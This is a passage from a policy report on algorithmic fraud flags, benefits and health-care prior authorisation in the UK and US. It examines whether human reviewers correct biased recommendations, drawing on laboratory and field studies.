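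The first assurance doesn't explain the ratio of 2.27, because other fields, such as a short record of work or addresses in Britain, can act as proxies for nationality. The second assurance could still be right if the disparity falls mainly on people from outside Europe, but DWP's figures put all foreign nationals in one group, so they can't show whether it does. The evidence that persuaded the IMA is secret.

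### Does a human decision answer the disparity?

DWP calls the caseworker "the ultimate safeguard". She is better placed to prevent wrongful refusals than most of the officials in the earlier sections. Much like the third reviewer above, she sees the evidence but not the score and decides before any money goes out. The fairness figures also suggest that caseworkers don't simply follow the flags, since they refused flagged requests from older people and couples much less often than those from other claimants.

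But the disparity arises before the caseworker opens the file. Even if she approves every legitimate request from a 60-year-old or a foreign national, those groups will still have faced more checks and delay. Like the Dutch officials, she can't see the pattern from her own files.

DWP's best reply is that the delay is short. The median delay was one day for requests that the model flagged and a caseworker approved, compared with zero days for requests that no fraud check picked out. Before the model and similar checks, every claimant had to attend an appointment before receiving an advance, so even a flagged claimant may be no worse off than before. These are good points, but the median doesn't show the longest waits, and this one excludes anyone whom a caseworker wrongly refused. Even one day can also be hard for someone who needs an advance because she has no money for food.

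Such a delay can also matter legally. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines systems that send uncertain cases to a human without a prediction. It argues that exposing some groups to more manual review and longer waits in this way can be a detriment under the Equality Act. Its examples are credit and reoffending, but the argument applies fairly well to advances. DWP would then have to show that the model was a proportionate way to prevent fraud.

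The age disparity would be the hardest to justify on that basis, because extra checks on people aged 55 to 65 catch relatively little fraud. The savings are also modest. According to Schofield's letter, the model directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 flagged requests that staff refused. If one flag in five was correct, as in the illustration, staff also checked roughly 28,000 requests that they then paid. Schofield adds that DWP's controls as a whole prevented much more fraud indirectly, but the model can't account for all of that.

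Data protection law may offer less help. The ICO proposes defining "decision" broadly, as "a conclusion or outcome", according to Wiggin's *Automated decision making ICO consults on guidance*. A flag could well qualify, and no human is involved in producing it. But the flag would also have to affect the person about as seriously as a legal decision would, and a one-day delay probably doesn't. A claimant who is paid late also has nothing to appeal. Claimants can appeal against a refusal, according to the transparency record, but the process is the same whether or not the model was involved.

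DWP concluded in July 2025 that there was "minimal concern" of discrimination and kept the model running, but promised to retrain it and repeat the analysis. Those steps would address the disparity more directly than the caseworker does. The department is now extending the approach to existing Universal Credit claims. In November 2026 it was testing AI to choose which ones to review, and again said that staff would make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). A review of an existing claim could last longer than a check on an advance, so the one-day figure can't show that being selected for review does little harm.

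### The Joint Committee's report of September 2026

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) on 14 September after an inquiry of more than a year. It found that the risks of AI are particularly acute for groups that already face disadvantage, such as Black and minority ethnic people, and gave the profiling of prisoners as one example. According to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, the committee also mentioned fraud detection in the benefits system among existing public uses of AI.

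On remedies, the committee found that people often don't know that AI has affected them and lack effective ways to challenge the result. Responsibility is scattered across many regulators, and developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. The advances model has the first of these problems, since a claimant whose payment arrives a day late has no way of knowing why. But DWP built the model itself, so it can't shift responsibility to a supplier.

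The committee made 20 recommendations. It called for an AI bill with stricter duties for riskier systems, prior approval for those that pose a high risk to human rights, and a single independent regulator to which people could bring concerns. Organisations would have to disclose when they use AI that significantly affects people and what they use it for. The committee also wanted clearer and stronger rules on automated decisions. It says in its summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement.

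According to Crick, the committee thought a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to form an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. DWP's caseworker does well on independence because she never sees the output. The disclosure duty would probably do more for people with flagged requests, if it covered systems that only choose whom to check. Someone who knew a model had selected her request could complain about the selection, and complaints from many older claimants might have exposed the age disparity before the department published it.

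The government had two months, until 14 November 2026, to respond. By 17 November it had not published a response.

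## The United States: two federal memoranda on AI and Medicare's prior authorisation pilot

DWP kept its advances model running after finding that it flagged people aged 55 to 65 unusually often and was less often right about them. Under a memorandum that the White House budget office sent to agencies in March 2024, an American federal agency with the same finding in early 2025 would probably have had to reduce the disparity, and to stop using the model if the agency couldn't deal with the risk of unlawful discrimination. In April 2025 the office replaced that memorandum with one that keeps most of the duties on human oversight but no longer requires agencies to test for differences between groups. In January 2026 Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people and some disabled people, began a pilot in which private companies use AI to review requests for treatment.

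### The Blueprint and the 2024 memorandum

The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* set out five non-binding principles. It listed protection from biased systems ("Algorithmic Discrimination Protections") and access to a human alternative ("Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback") as separate principles.

Shalanda Young, then director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), turned human oversight and the protection of vulnerable groups into duties for federal agencies in memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024). The strictest duties applied to "rights-impacting" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights, opportunities or access to government services. Agencies had to presume that this included AI used to decide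 on benefits, detect benefit fraud or allocate care in public insurance. From 1 December 2024, they had to follow the memorandum's minimum practices or stop using the system, unless they had an extension or a waiver. Like Canada's Directive, the memorandum bound agencies but gave claimants no right to enforce it.

Two clauses of Young's memorandum connected human oversight with protection from bias. If monitoring revealed a new risk to people's rights, the agency had to reduce it, and Young gave "more stringent human intervention requirements" as one way to do so. An agency that found its model unreliable for one group could therefore send more of that group's cases to officials. The other clause let an agency waive the right to opt out of AI and have a human decide instead, if the agency showed that the human alternative would be less fair, for example because it put a protected group at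 a disadvantage. Few of the texts in the earlier sections allow for the possibility that officials are more biased than the software.

### The two memoranda compared

Russell Vought, Young's successor, rescinded her memorandum on 3 April 2025 and replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025).

| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
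| --- | --- | --- |
| Systems covered | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI | "High-impact" AI |
| Testing before use | In a real-world context | Must reflect expected real-world outcomes |
| Impact assessment | Benefits, data and risks, especially to underserved communities | Benefits, data, costs and effects on civil rights and privacy |
| Human oversight | Identify decisions that need additional oversight | Oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" |
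| Staff training | Includes automation bias | Interpreting output and managing risks |
| Human review of the system after launch | At least once a year | Periodic, where feasible |
| Notice of an adverse decision | Required | No such duty |
| Human review and appeal | Where practicable | When appropriate |
| Opt-out | Where practicable, except in fraud detection | Only in pilots, when possible |
| Differences between groups | Test, mitigate and monitor | No specific test |
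| Affected communities | Agencies must consult them | Users and the public can give feedback, where appropriate |

The basic test for coverage is almost the same. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety, "whether there is or is not human oversight". An American agency therefore can't avoid the duties just by adding a reviewer, whereas a British organisation can avoid the four safeguards if the reviewer's involvement is meaningful. The American agency could still argue that the reviewer relied mainly on the file, so the AI's output was not a principal basis for the decision.

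Vought's memorandum makes it a little easier for an agency to argue that a use of AI is not covered. Under Young's memorandum, an agency had to presume that a listed use was covered if the AI significantly influenced the outcome. Under Vought's, the presumption applies only if the AI is a principal basis for the outcome. Vought also removed emotion detection and decisions about protecting children, older people and disabled people from the list, although such uses can still meet the general definition. Neither memorandum covers systems that only follow rules written by people, so neither would have covered Robodebt.

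### What the 2025 memorandum removed and kept

Vought removed these duties on bias and affected groups:

- to assess whether other data fields could act as proxies for a protected trait
- to test whether the system performs significantly worse for some demographic groups
- to reduce disparities that cause harmful bias or make government less equitable, even where they are lawful
- to consult affected communities, including underserved ones
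- to pay particular attention to risks to underserved communities in the impact assessment

Other protections remain in weaker or more general wording. An agency must describe any information about legally protected groups in its data, and its impact assessment must cover effects on civil rights and any planned measures against unlawful discrimination. After launch, it must check, where feasible, for harm that may violate civil rights law. Young had told agencies to stop using a system if they could not sufficiently reduce discrimination, whereas Vought tells them to stop if "proper risk mitigation is not possible", a condition that could cover discrimination but doesn't mention it.

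A careful agency might still compare results by group, because it's hard to know otherwise whether a system discriminates unlawfully. But an agency could meet the 2025 requirements by confirming that its model doesn't use race. In a list of ways AI can cause harm, Young includes outputs that "have a discriminatory effect", while Vought refers to outputs that discriminate "on the basis of a protected characteristic". A model that disadvantages an ethnic minority by using postcodes fits Young's wording more clearly.

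Most of the oversight duties remain. Agencies must train the people who operate high-impact systems, provide suitable human oversight and, when practicable, build in a fail-safe that limits harm. They must also offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the impact assessment, and a named person must sign to accept the risk. The signature is a useful addition because it makes clear who is responsible if the risk was too high.

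The loss of safeguards against bias also weakens this oversight. A reviewer needs to know where a system tends to be wrong, but the 2025 memorandum does not require anyone to calculate the system's error rates for different groups. A claimant has a right to appeal but may not know that AI played a part, because the memorandum drops the duty to tell people about adverse decisions.

### The administration's reasons and the replies

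Officials argued that the earlier rules slowed agencies down. The White House (2025) quoted Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, who blamed a widening gap in AI adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". Lynne Parker of the White House science office said the new policy would make agencies more efficient and support a competitive American AI market, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Memos on AI Acquisition, Innovation*. Vought also wanted risk management to be proportionate, with as few requirements as necessary.

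The complaint about bureaucracy has some independent support. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) had found that the growing body of AI guidance, on top of existing procurement rules, could be hard for agencies and suppliers to navigate. It considers the two memoranda similar in some respects but calls the newer one "more flexible, agency-driven". Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* likewise stresses what the administration kept.

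The general structure still has impact assessments, waivers and a deadline for switching off systems that don't comply, but there is much less continuity on bias. The case against bureaucracy also doesn't justify ending comparisons between groups, because agencies must test their systems anyway. Breaking down the results by age would add little work for an agency that knows people's ages. Ethnicity is harder because agencies often have no record of it, but either Young or Vought could have narrowed the duty for that reason.

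### Waivers, exemptions and the April 2026 deadline

Vought gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to document that their high-impact systems followed the minimum practices. Agencies must "safely discontinue" any that don't. Most must also publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year.

An agency may be able to keep using a benefits model that falls short of the minimum practices. It can decide that the model is not high-impact. Its chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risks overall or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The officer can also certify the model as a pilot of limited scale and duration. A pilot is exempt from the minimum practices, but the agency must still apply them where practicable and let people opt in and out when possible.

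Agencies must publish a summary of each waiver and of each decision about whether a system is high-impact, with reasons, or state that they have none. These summaries matter as much as any count of discontinued systems, because an agency that has discontinued none may have fixed its systems or exempted them. Under Young's memorandum, only the chief AI officer could decide that a listed use was not covered, and the officer had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days. Now another official can make the decision and notify the chief AI officer in writing, and OMB receives the decision on request.

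### How WISeR reviews a request for treatment

Traditional Medicare has mostly let doctors treat patients first and bill afterwards. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model introduces prior authorisation, under which doctors ask in advance whether Medicare will pay, for 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain and electrical nerve stimulators. Emergency and inpatient-only services are exempt. The pilot began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to run until the end of 2031.

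The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, chose these services because it considers them prone to fraud or waste, or likely to be of low value to patients. CMS reports in its notice of the pilot that earlier, limited prior authorisation schemes contributed to significant reductions in spending on the services they covered (Federal Register, 2025).

Six private companies, one in each state, review the requests. They use AI to make the initial decisions, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. A licensed clinician must review any refusal, which the programme calls a "non-affirmation", before it is issued. CMS lists this rule among its safeguards against inappropriate refusals. A doctor can treat the patient without asking in advance, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

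The design resembles DWP's in that software can approve a request but a human must review a refusal. Clinicians are also competent to assess whether a patient needs an injection, but it is less clear whether they have enough time and authority to override the software. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, raised this question in October 2026, according to The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026). CMS answers more generally that the clinicians follow "standardized, transparent and evidence-based procedures".

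BBC Science Focus' *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* describes a patient named Magnuson whose doctors requested a steroid injection three times, adding documents after the first refusal. After the third refusal he learned, as he understood it, that AI had made the decision. If so, the company broke the rule, but a clinician may have approved the refusal without leaving any sign of it that he could see. Magnuson had no way to tell which had happened, and patients in that position can't easily complain that no person considered their case.

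### A share of the savings

CMS pays each company a percentage of the savings it attributes to that company's reviews. The company earns nothing from approving a request. It loses its payment for a refusal if an appeal succeeds. Low scores for timeliness and accuracy also reduce its pay, but only by 5% to 10%, according to records that EFF obtained through a lawsuit.

Suppose, with invented figures, that two companies each review 1,000 requests for a $1,000 treatment and receive 20% of the savings. For each company, 150 requests are for treatment Medicare shouldn't cover. The careful company refuses only those. The strict company refuses another 150 that it should have approved, loses 30 of these on appeal and has its pay cut by the maximum 10%.

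| | Careful company | Strict company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right refusals | 150 | 150 |
| Wrong refusals | 0 | 150 |
| Refusals reversed on appeal | 0 | 30 |
| Refusals that earn a payment | 150 | 270 |
| Payment for each | $200 | $180 |
| Total | $30,000 | $48,600 |

The strict company earns 62% more. It would earn less than the careful one only if patients and doctors got at least 134 of its 150 wrong refusals overturned. CMS can impose stronger penalties by withholding all payment or removing a company from the programme. These might well deter a company like the strict one, half of whose refusals are wrong. But CMS would first have to find the pattern in its audits, and a smaller excess of refusals would be harder to spot.

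Each time the clinician overturns a refusal, the company that runs the review loses a potential payment. This doesn't show that companies press their clinicians to refuse, and a professional may resist such pressure. But unlike the officials in the earlier sections, she works for a business that can earn a fee from each refusal.

### Resubmission and appeal

After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as many times as she likes, according to Mondaq's *CMS Releases FAQ Discussing New WISeR Model*. Resubmitting is free for the patient but takes time. It suits cases where a document was missing, but it did not help Magnuson.

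The doctor can also provide the treatment without approval, bill Medicare and appeal if it refuses to pay. According to National Law Review, CMS takes back the company's payment if the appeal succeeds. But someone has to risk an unpaid bill first. A wealthy patient or a large hospital may be able to do that, while a patient on a small pension probably can't, so the people least able to bear a wrong refusal are also the least likely to get it overturned and cost the company its fee.

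Since July 2026, CMS has been introducing an exemption for doctors and other providers with good records, starting in Washington State. To qualify, they need an approval rate of 90% on at least ten requests, according to National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026). This directs review towards providers with more refusals, which is sensible if the refusals are right, but wrong refusals will keep those providers' patients subject to checks. A small practice with nine requests can't qualify even if the company approves all nine.

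### Refusals and delays in 2026

Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*, citing the Washington Post, reports that about 62% of requests in Texas were approved initially, and that the rate rose to 84% after physicians reviewed the rest. Physicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests they reviewed (22 of every 38).

Without the physicians, the refusal rate in Texas would have been 38% instead of 16%. This is good evidence that they were not simply accepting the initial result. It also suggests that the first stage was often wrong or rejected many requests with incomplete paperwork. The figures cover one state for a short period, and they don't show how many of the remaining refusals were correct. Private Medicare plans often approve more than 90% of requests, but for a different mix of services.

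Results elsewhere look worse. Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, according to EFF, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. High refusal rates could be appropriate for services with a lot of waste, but CMS itself wrote to Virtix in March about "denial patterns that raise questions", according to released letters that Hanson cites in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*.

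Delay was the better documented problem. The companies are supposed to answer within three days, but one request waited 83 days. In February, 459 patients' cases in New Jersey were awaiting a decision letter, and the Arizona company had sent no letters. The companies blamed the rushed start and technical faults, and the Arizona company said it was meeting its review deadlines by the end of the month. Senator Cantwell's office published a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State. Hospitals said in April that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks.

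The hospital association that ran the survey has an interest in less paperwork, and Cantwell opposes the pilot. Hanson also points out that the letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care. But a delay of several weeks itself harms someone in severe pain, and doctors who answered a feedback form in Ohio described patients crying while they waited. The rule on clinicians doesn't address these delays, because it applies only once there is a refusal to review.

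In June, Representative DelBene's office (2026) asked CMS for each state's waiting times, appeal rate and numbers of approvals, refusals and dismissals. CMS treats a dismissal as a separate type of decision, so the rule on clinicians may not cover it, even though a dismissal also leaves the patient without approval.

### Bias, and whether the federal memorandum applies

These figures don't show whether the AI makes more mistakes about some patients than others. EFF asked for any tests of the companies' software for bias, and its case page still describes the safeguards as unclear. Errors could easily be uneven if, for example, software that learned from past records misjudged patients whose doctors write brief notes, or disabled people under 65, who are a minority in Medicare. If Young's memorandum covered the system, it would have required CMS to look for such differences.

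Vought's memorandum presumes that AI is high-impact if it is a principal basis for allocating care in public insurance, and it covers systems that contractors use on an agency's behalf. WISeR seems to meet both conditions. CMS could reply that a clinician decides on every refusal, but the initial result still determines which requests the clinician sees. CMS could also claim the exemption for pilots, but a six-year programme in six states may not count as "limited scale and duration". If the memorandum applies in full, CMS must train the reviewers, monitor the system and offer appeals, but it has no specific duty to compare error rates between groups.

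WISeR's future depends more on Congress. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that CMS should have submitted the notice launching the pilot to Congress first, because the notice substantially affects the rights of providers and patients. Democrats then tried to repeal the pilot, but the Senate rejected the attempt along party lines on 16 July (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). A Republican-led House committee had voted in June to bar funding for the pilot, but that bill stalled. The temporary law that funds the government, including WISeR, expires on 11 December 2026.

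## Experiments: do human reviewers correct biased recommendations?

In Texas, physicians approved about 58% of the Medicare requests that had failed the first stage of review, so human reviewers can disagree with software. But they can reverse many wrong decisions without correcting the software's bias, still leaving one group much worse off than another. In laboratory experiments, people who received biased recommendations mostly failed to correct them, and their own choices often shifted in the direction of the bias. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, however, child welfare workers made decisions that were less racially unequal than the ones their software would have produced alone.

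### How many errors a reviewer has to catch

If software wrongly flags 2% of honest claimants in group A and 6% in group B, and reviewers catch 30% of these errors in both groups, then 1.4% of honest claimants in group A and 4.2% in group B are still wrongly flagged after the review. Those in group B remain three times as likely to be wrongly flagged.

The review still spares 60 of every 10,000 honest claimants in group A and 180 in group B, and it narrows the gap between the groups from 4 percentage points to 2.8. But as long as reviewers catch the same share of errors in both groups, group B's error rate stays three times group A's unless they catch every error. To bring group B down to 1.4%, group A's rate after review, they would have to catch about 77% of group B's errors, since 6% × (1 − 0.77) ≈ 1.4%.

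| Share of errors caught | Group A after review | Group B after review | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.0% | 6.0% | 3 |
| 30% in both groups | 1.4% | 4.2% | 3 |
| 90% in both groups | 0.2% | 0.6% | 3 |
| 40% in A, 20% in B | 1.2% | 4.8% | 4 |
| 30% in A, 77% in B | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1 |

Selective adherence could produce the result in the fourth row, where reviewers clear a smaller share of group B's wrongful flags. The review then worsens the inequality, even though it helps some people in both groups. An agency therefore can't tell from the number of overrides whether its reviewers are reducing bias. It needs to know whether they catch a larger share of the errors in the group that the software treats worse.

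### Hiring and lending decisions in Italy and Germany

In 2023, the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, ran one of the largest experiments on this question, with 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). To produce results for the professionals to predict, the researchers first asked 528 people in Italy and Germany to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, and to play a game in which they received a small loan, saw it triple and decided how much to pay back.

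The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. A "fair" version used only age, education, income and an interview score, which came from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Each professional saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. About a third decided alone, a third saw the fair model's grades and a third saw the generic model's. The researchers told the last group that relying on the software might lead them to discriminate. They paid everyone according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

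The professionals made little use of either model. Even when a model most strongly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The warning about discrimination did not change this, since they followed the generic model as often as the fair one. They also rated the two models as about equally fair.

Bankers who decided alone got back about 109 points on a loan of 100, no better than if they had chosen at random. They would have got about 115 by following the fair model and 120 by following the generic one. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, describes the bankers' behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. This is roughly the opposite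 of automation bias.

A biased model still influenced professionals who mostly ignored it. Professionals who decided alone favoured women over otherwise similar men by about 4 percentage points. This preference disappeared among those who saw the fair model. Among those who saw the generic model, choices moved towards men and away from Italians. The two publications differ on the size of the shift towards men. According to the conference paper, the preference for women turned into discrimination against them. The detailed analysis in the longer report finds such a reversal among male professionals and describes the overall effect as less discrimination against men.

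The fair model did not make the decisions fair either. German professionals still favoured German applicants when they used it, although the model ignored nationality. Professionals who had said beforehand that they preferred women or Italians also chose them more often, and this effect was about as strong with either model as with no model. So when professionals overrode a recommendation, they were partly following their own preferences.

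An important limit of the experiment as a test of oversight is that the professionals saw only the six facts about each applicant that the generic model used. A banker normally knows things that help her judge a loan, but her experience is of little use in guessing how much a stranger will return in a game. The professionals therefore had almost no way to tell when the model was wrong about someone.

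The generic model was also more profitable, so the professionals had a financial reason to follow the discriminatory advice. Employers and lenders may have the same incentive. In follow-up interviews, 13 volunteers generally put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and said they needed clearer guidance on when to override the advice. They also complained that they got no feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

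The EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission team behind the study, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. This conclusion seems right for a reviewer who has the same data as the machine and whose pay depends on results. The experiment is weaker evidence about a caseworker who can ask for more information, such as a payslip.

### Résumés and biased recommendations in the United States

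Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found much closer agreement between people and software. They recruited American adults online for a résumé-screening experiment and obtained usable data from 528 of them. In each round, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three candidates to interview.

Two of the candidates were white and two belonged to one other group, either Black, Asian or Hispanic. All were men, and the researchers had tested the four résumés beforehand to make sure they were about equally strong. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, which let the researchers discard the answers of participants who weren't paying attention. Because participants had to choose three people, those who avoided the unqualified candidate always chose two from one group and one from the other.

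All participants first chose candidates without AI recommendations. In three further rounds, they saw simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or extremely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on how three real language models screened résumés. Some participants saw bias that matched common American stereotypes about race and status, and others saw bias in the opposite direction. The table gives the results for well-paid, high-status jobs.

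| Recommendations | AI favoured white candidates | Participants chose a white majority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Not applicable | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately biased against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Only white candidates recommended | 100% | 90% |
| Only non-white candidates recommended | 0% | 9% |

The university announced these results in November 2025 under the title *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds*. That title fits the middle rows, where participants reproduced a moderate bias almost exactly. They resisted extreme bias a little, by about 10 percentage points for high-status jobs and 14 or 15 points for low-status ones.

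Participants with a low opinion of the AI's recommendations were still influenced by them. When the AI recommended only non-white candidates for high-status jobs, participants who considered its recommendations poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to choose a white majority than they had been without it. Participants who said the recommendations were unimportant changed their choices by only 4 points on average when the extreme bias matched the usual stereotypes, but by 49 points when it reversed them. People may notice a bias more easily if they have heard of it, but an automated decision system can also produce unfamiliar biases, such as a tendency to make mistakes about people whose income varies from fortnight to fortnight.

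These results don't show that people will accept an obviously bad recommendation, because the software never recommended the unqualified candidate. The four serious candidates were equally qualified, so a participant who followed the AI was using its advice to break a tie and made no mistake about any individual. The unfairness was in the pattern of recommendations, and each participant saw only three sets of them.

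Ties and near-ties are common in hiring, though, and perhaps in benefit offices, where a file may reasonably go either way. In such cases a biased recommendation can decide the outcome without anyone ignoring contrary evidence.

The researchers also tested whether an implicit association test could reduce bias. Half the participants took it before screening résumés, and half took it afterwards. The test measured how quickly they associated racial groups with words or pictures suggesting high or low status. Participants who took it first selected candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job about 13% more often. This effect is uncertain, however, because none of the direct comparisons between pairs of conditions was statistically significant. Participants' scores didn't help predict their choices, so if the test works, it may do so by reminding people about stereotypes in general.

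The researchers excluded about a third of the original 2,300 trials, 345 because the participant had chosen the unqualified candidate and 429 because an error had given the wrong proportions of recommendations in the neutral and moderate conditions. Most participants also had little hiring experience, but those with more did not seem less susceptible.

The 55% in Europe is how often people picked the applicant with the better grade, while the 90% in America is how often they picked a majority from the favoured group, so the two figures can't be compared directly. Still, the Americans clearly relied on the software much more. One likely reason is that the European applicants differed in ways the professionals cared about, such as income and interview score, while the American candidates gave people no other reason to choose. If so, people depend on a recommendation most when the candidates'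 files don't give them enough to decide.

Working recruiters have sometimes corrected a bias of this kind. In a comparison of real recruiting processes, recruiters' lists of candidates were fairer to both sexes than the software's, and became fairer the longer the recruiters deliberated. The fairest lists came from recruiters who first looked at the recommended candidates and then searched for others themselves. Participants in the American experiment could not search for others because they could see only the five résumés.

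### Public officials and stereotypes

In 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three Dutch experiments that tested automation bias and selective adherence separately. Gaudeul and colleagues cite this work as directly related to their own. Participants saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.

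The 605 participants in the first experiment did not follow the algorithm more readily than the expert. The second experiment, with 904 participants, gave the same result. The researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background in this experiment and found that participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert made no significant difference.

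The first two experiments used members of the public, and the third used 1,345 civil servants. In the third, the researchers again found no automation bias, but they also found no selective adherence. They ran it shortly after the childcare benefits scandal and suggested that officials had become more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, since few Dutch officials can have missed the news. But the civil servants may also have given the answers they knew to be proper, in an exercise that affected no real teacher. It is also unclear how long such alertness would last in an office with a backlog.

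The finding on automation bias is only that people didn't trust an algorithm more than a human expert. They could still have given too much weight to both. A benefits official who accepts an algorithm's wrong flag harms the claimant just as much if she would have accepted the same tip from a colleague.

An earlier American experiment also found that people used advice differently depending on race. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people recruited online to predict the risks posed by criminal defendants awaiting trial, and showed only some of them a risk score. Using the score led people to predict higher risks for Black defendants and lower risks for white ones. Participants also couldn't judge how accurate the score or their own predictions were. They were not judges, who have training and must give reasons, but the result suggests that people can add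 their own bias when they interpret a score.

Selective adherence and the effect Green and Chen found both move outcomes towards the row of the worked example in which reviewers catch 40% of group A's errors and 20% of group B's. Neither study measured how many errors reviewers caught in each group on real cases, so the size of the effect in a working agency is unknown.

### Child welfare screening in Allegheny County

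Since 2016, staff who screen reports of possible child abuse and neglect in Allegheny County have used a risk score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The tool uses administrative data to estimate how likely a judge is to order a child's removal from home within two years of the report (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). Screeners consider the score with other information and decide whether to investigate or dismiss the report. Investigation is the default for the highest scores, according to *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protective Services* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2022), but the score does not dictate the decision.

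For a time, a technical fault caused the system to miscalculate some of the scores it showed to screeners. Researchers could later work out what the correct scores would have been. In 2020, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The screeners couldn't see the correct score, so they must have noticed that the displayed one didn't fit what else they knew about the family.

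This is better evidence of human correction than any of the laboratory experiments provide, because the errors were real and the decisions affected real families. However, the errors came from a computing fault, which can give a family a score that looks odd beside its file. Bias against a group may be harder to notice because the scores can look ordinary, especially to someone who shares the assumptions in the data.

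*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced screeners followed the scores more closely than senior colleagues who had done the job before the tool arrived. Child welfare agencies lose staff quickly, so the county may gradually lose the people most used to judging a report without a score. Following the score less closely isn't always an improvement, and senior screeners were also more likely to order an investigation in cases with similar scores.

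Another group of researchers looked directly at race, comparing what the screeners had decided with what would have happened if the county had let the score decide, which it doesn't do. In their original paper, the gap between the investigation rates of Black and white children was 20 percentage points for the score alone and 9 points for the screeners who used it. The main finding held when they repeated the analysis with updated data from the county.

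GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a summary by members of the team, gives an example of how this happened. One worker read a family's criminal and medical records only for evidence that the parents were abusing drugs. She disregarded a ten-year-old prison sentence because it had nothing to do with the family's present situation. If such old records are more common among Black families, a worker who ignores the irrelevant ones will narrow the racial gap without thinking about race. The researchers leave open whether workers narrowed it intentionally.

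### Did the screeners correct the tool, or the tool the screeners?

Rittenhouse and her colleagues instead examined how screeners' decisions changed after the county introduced the tool, and found that racial disparities fell. The last two rows below show their figures as summarized in Allegheny County's *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*.

| Comparison | Measure | Gap between Black and white children |
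| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool alone, then screeners with the tool | Investigation rate | From 20 to 9 percentage points |
| Screeners before the tool, then with it | Investigation rate, highest-risk reports | From 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points |
| Screeners before the tool, then with it | Removal rate after a report led to an investigation | From 4.3 to 1.2 percentage points |

The first row suggests that people improved on the software's recommendations, while the other two suggest that using the software led to better decisions than people made without it. Both can be true. Before the tool, a screener may have judged similar reports differently depending on the family. The tool scored the same records in the same way, and she could still disregard records that didn't matter. Only the first row bears directly on whether reviewers correct biased recommendations, but the others are a reminder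 that unaided human decisions may be the more biased ones.

According to the county's summary, screeners use the tool "with caution", and their decisions have moved closer to the predicted risk since they began using it. They therefore took the score into account without copying it, whereas the European professionals largely ignored it.

It is less clear who benefited. According to Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), the disparity in open cases fell because the county opened cases for more white children. Logan Stapleton, one of the researchers who compared screeners with the tool alone, told the Associated Press that the tool was "not decreasing the impact among Black families", and considered the county's strong statements about accuracy and disparity misleading. A Black family investigated under the old system might well have been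 investigated under the new one too.

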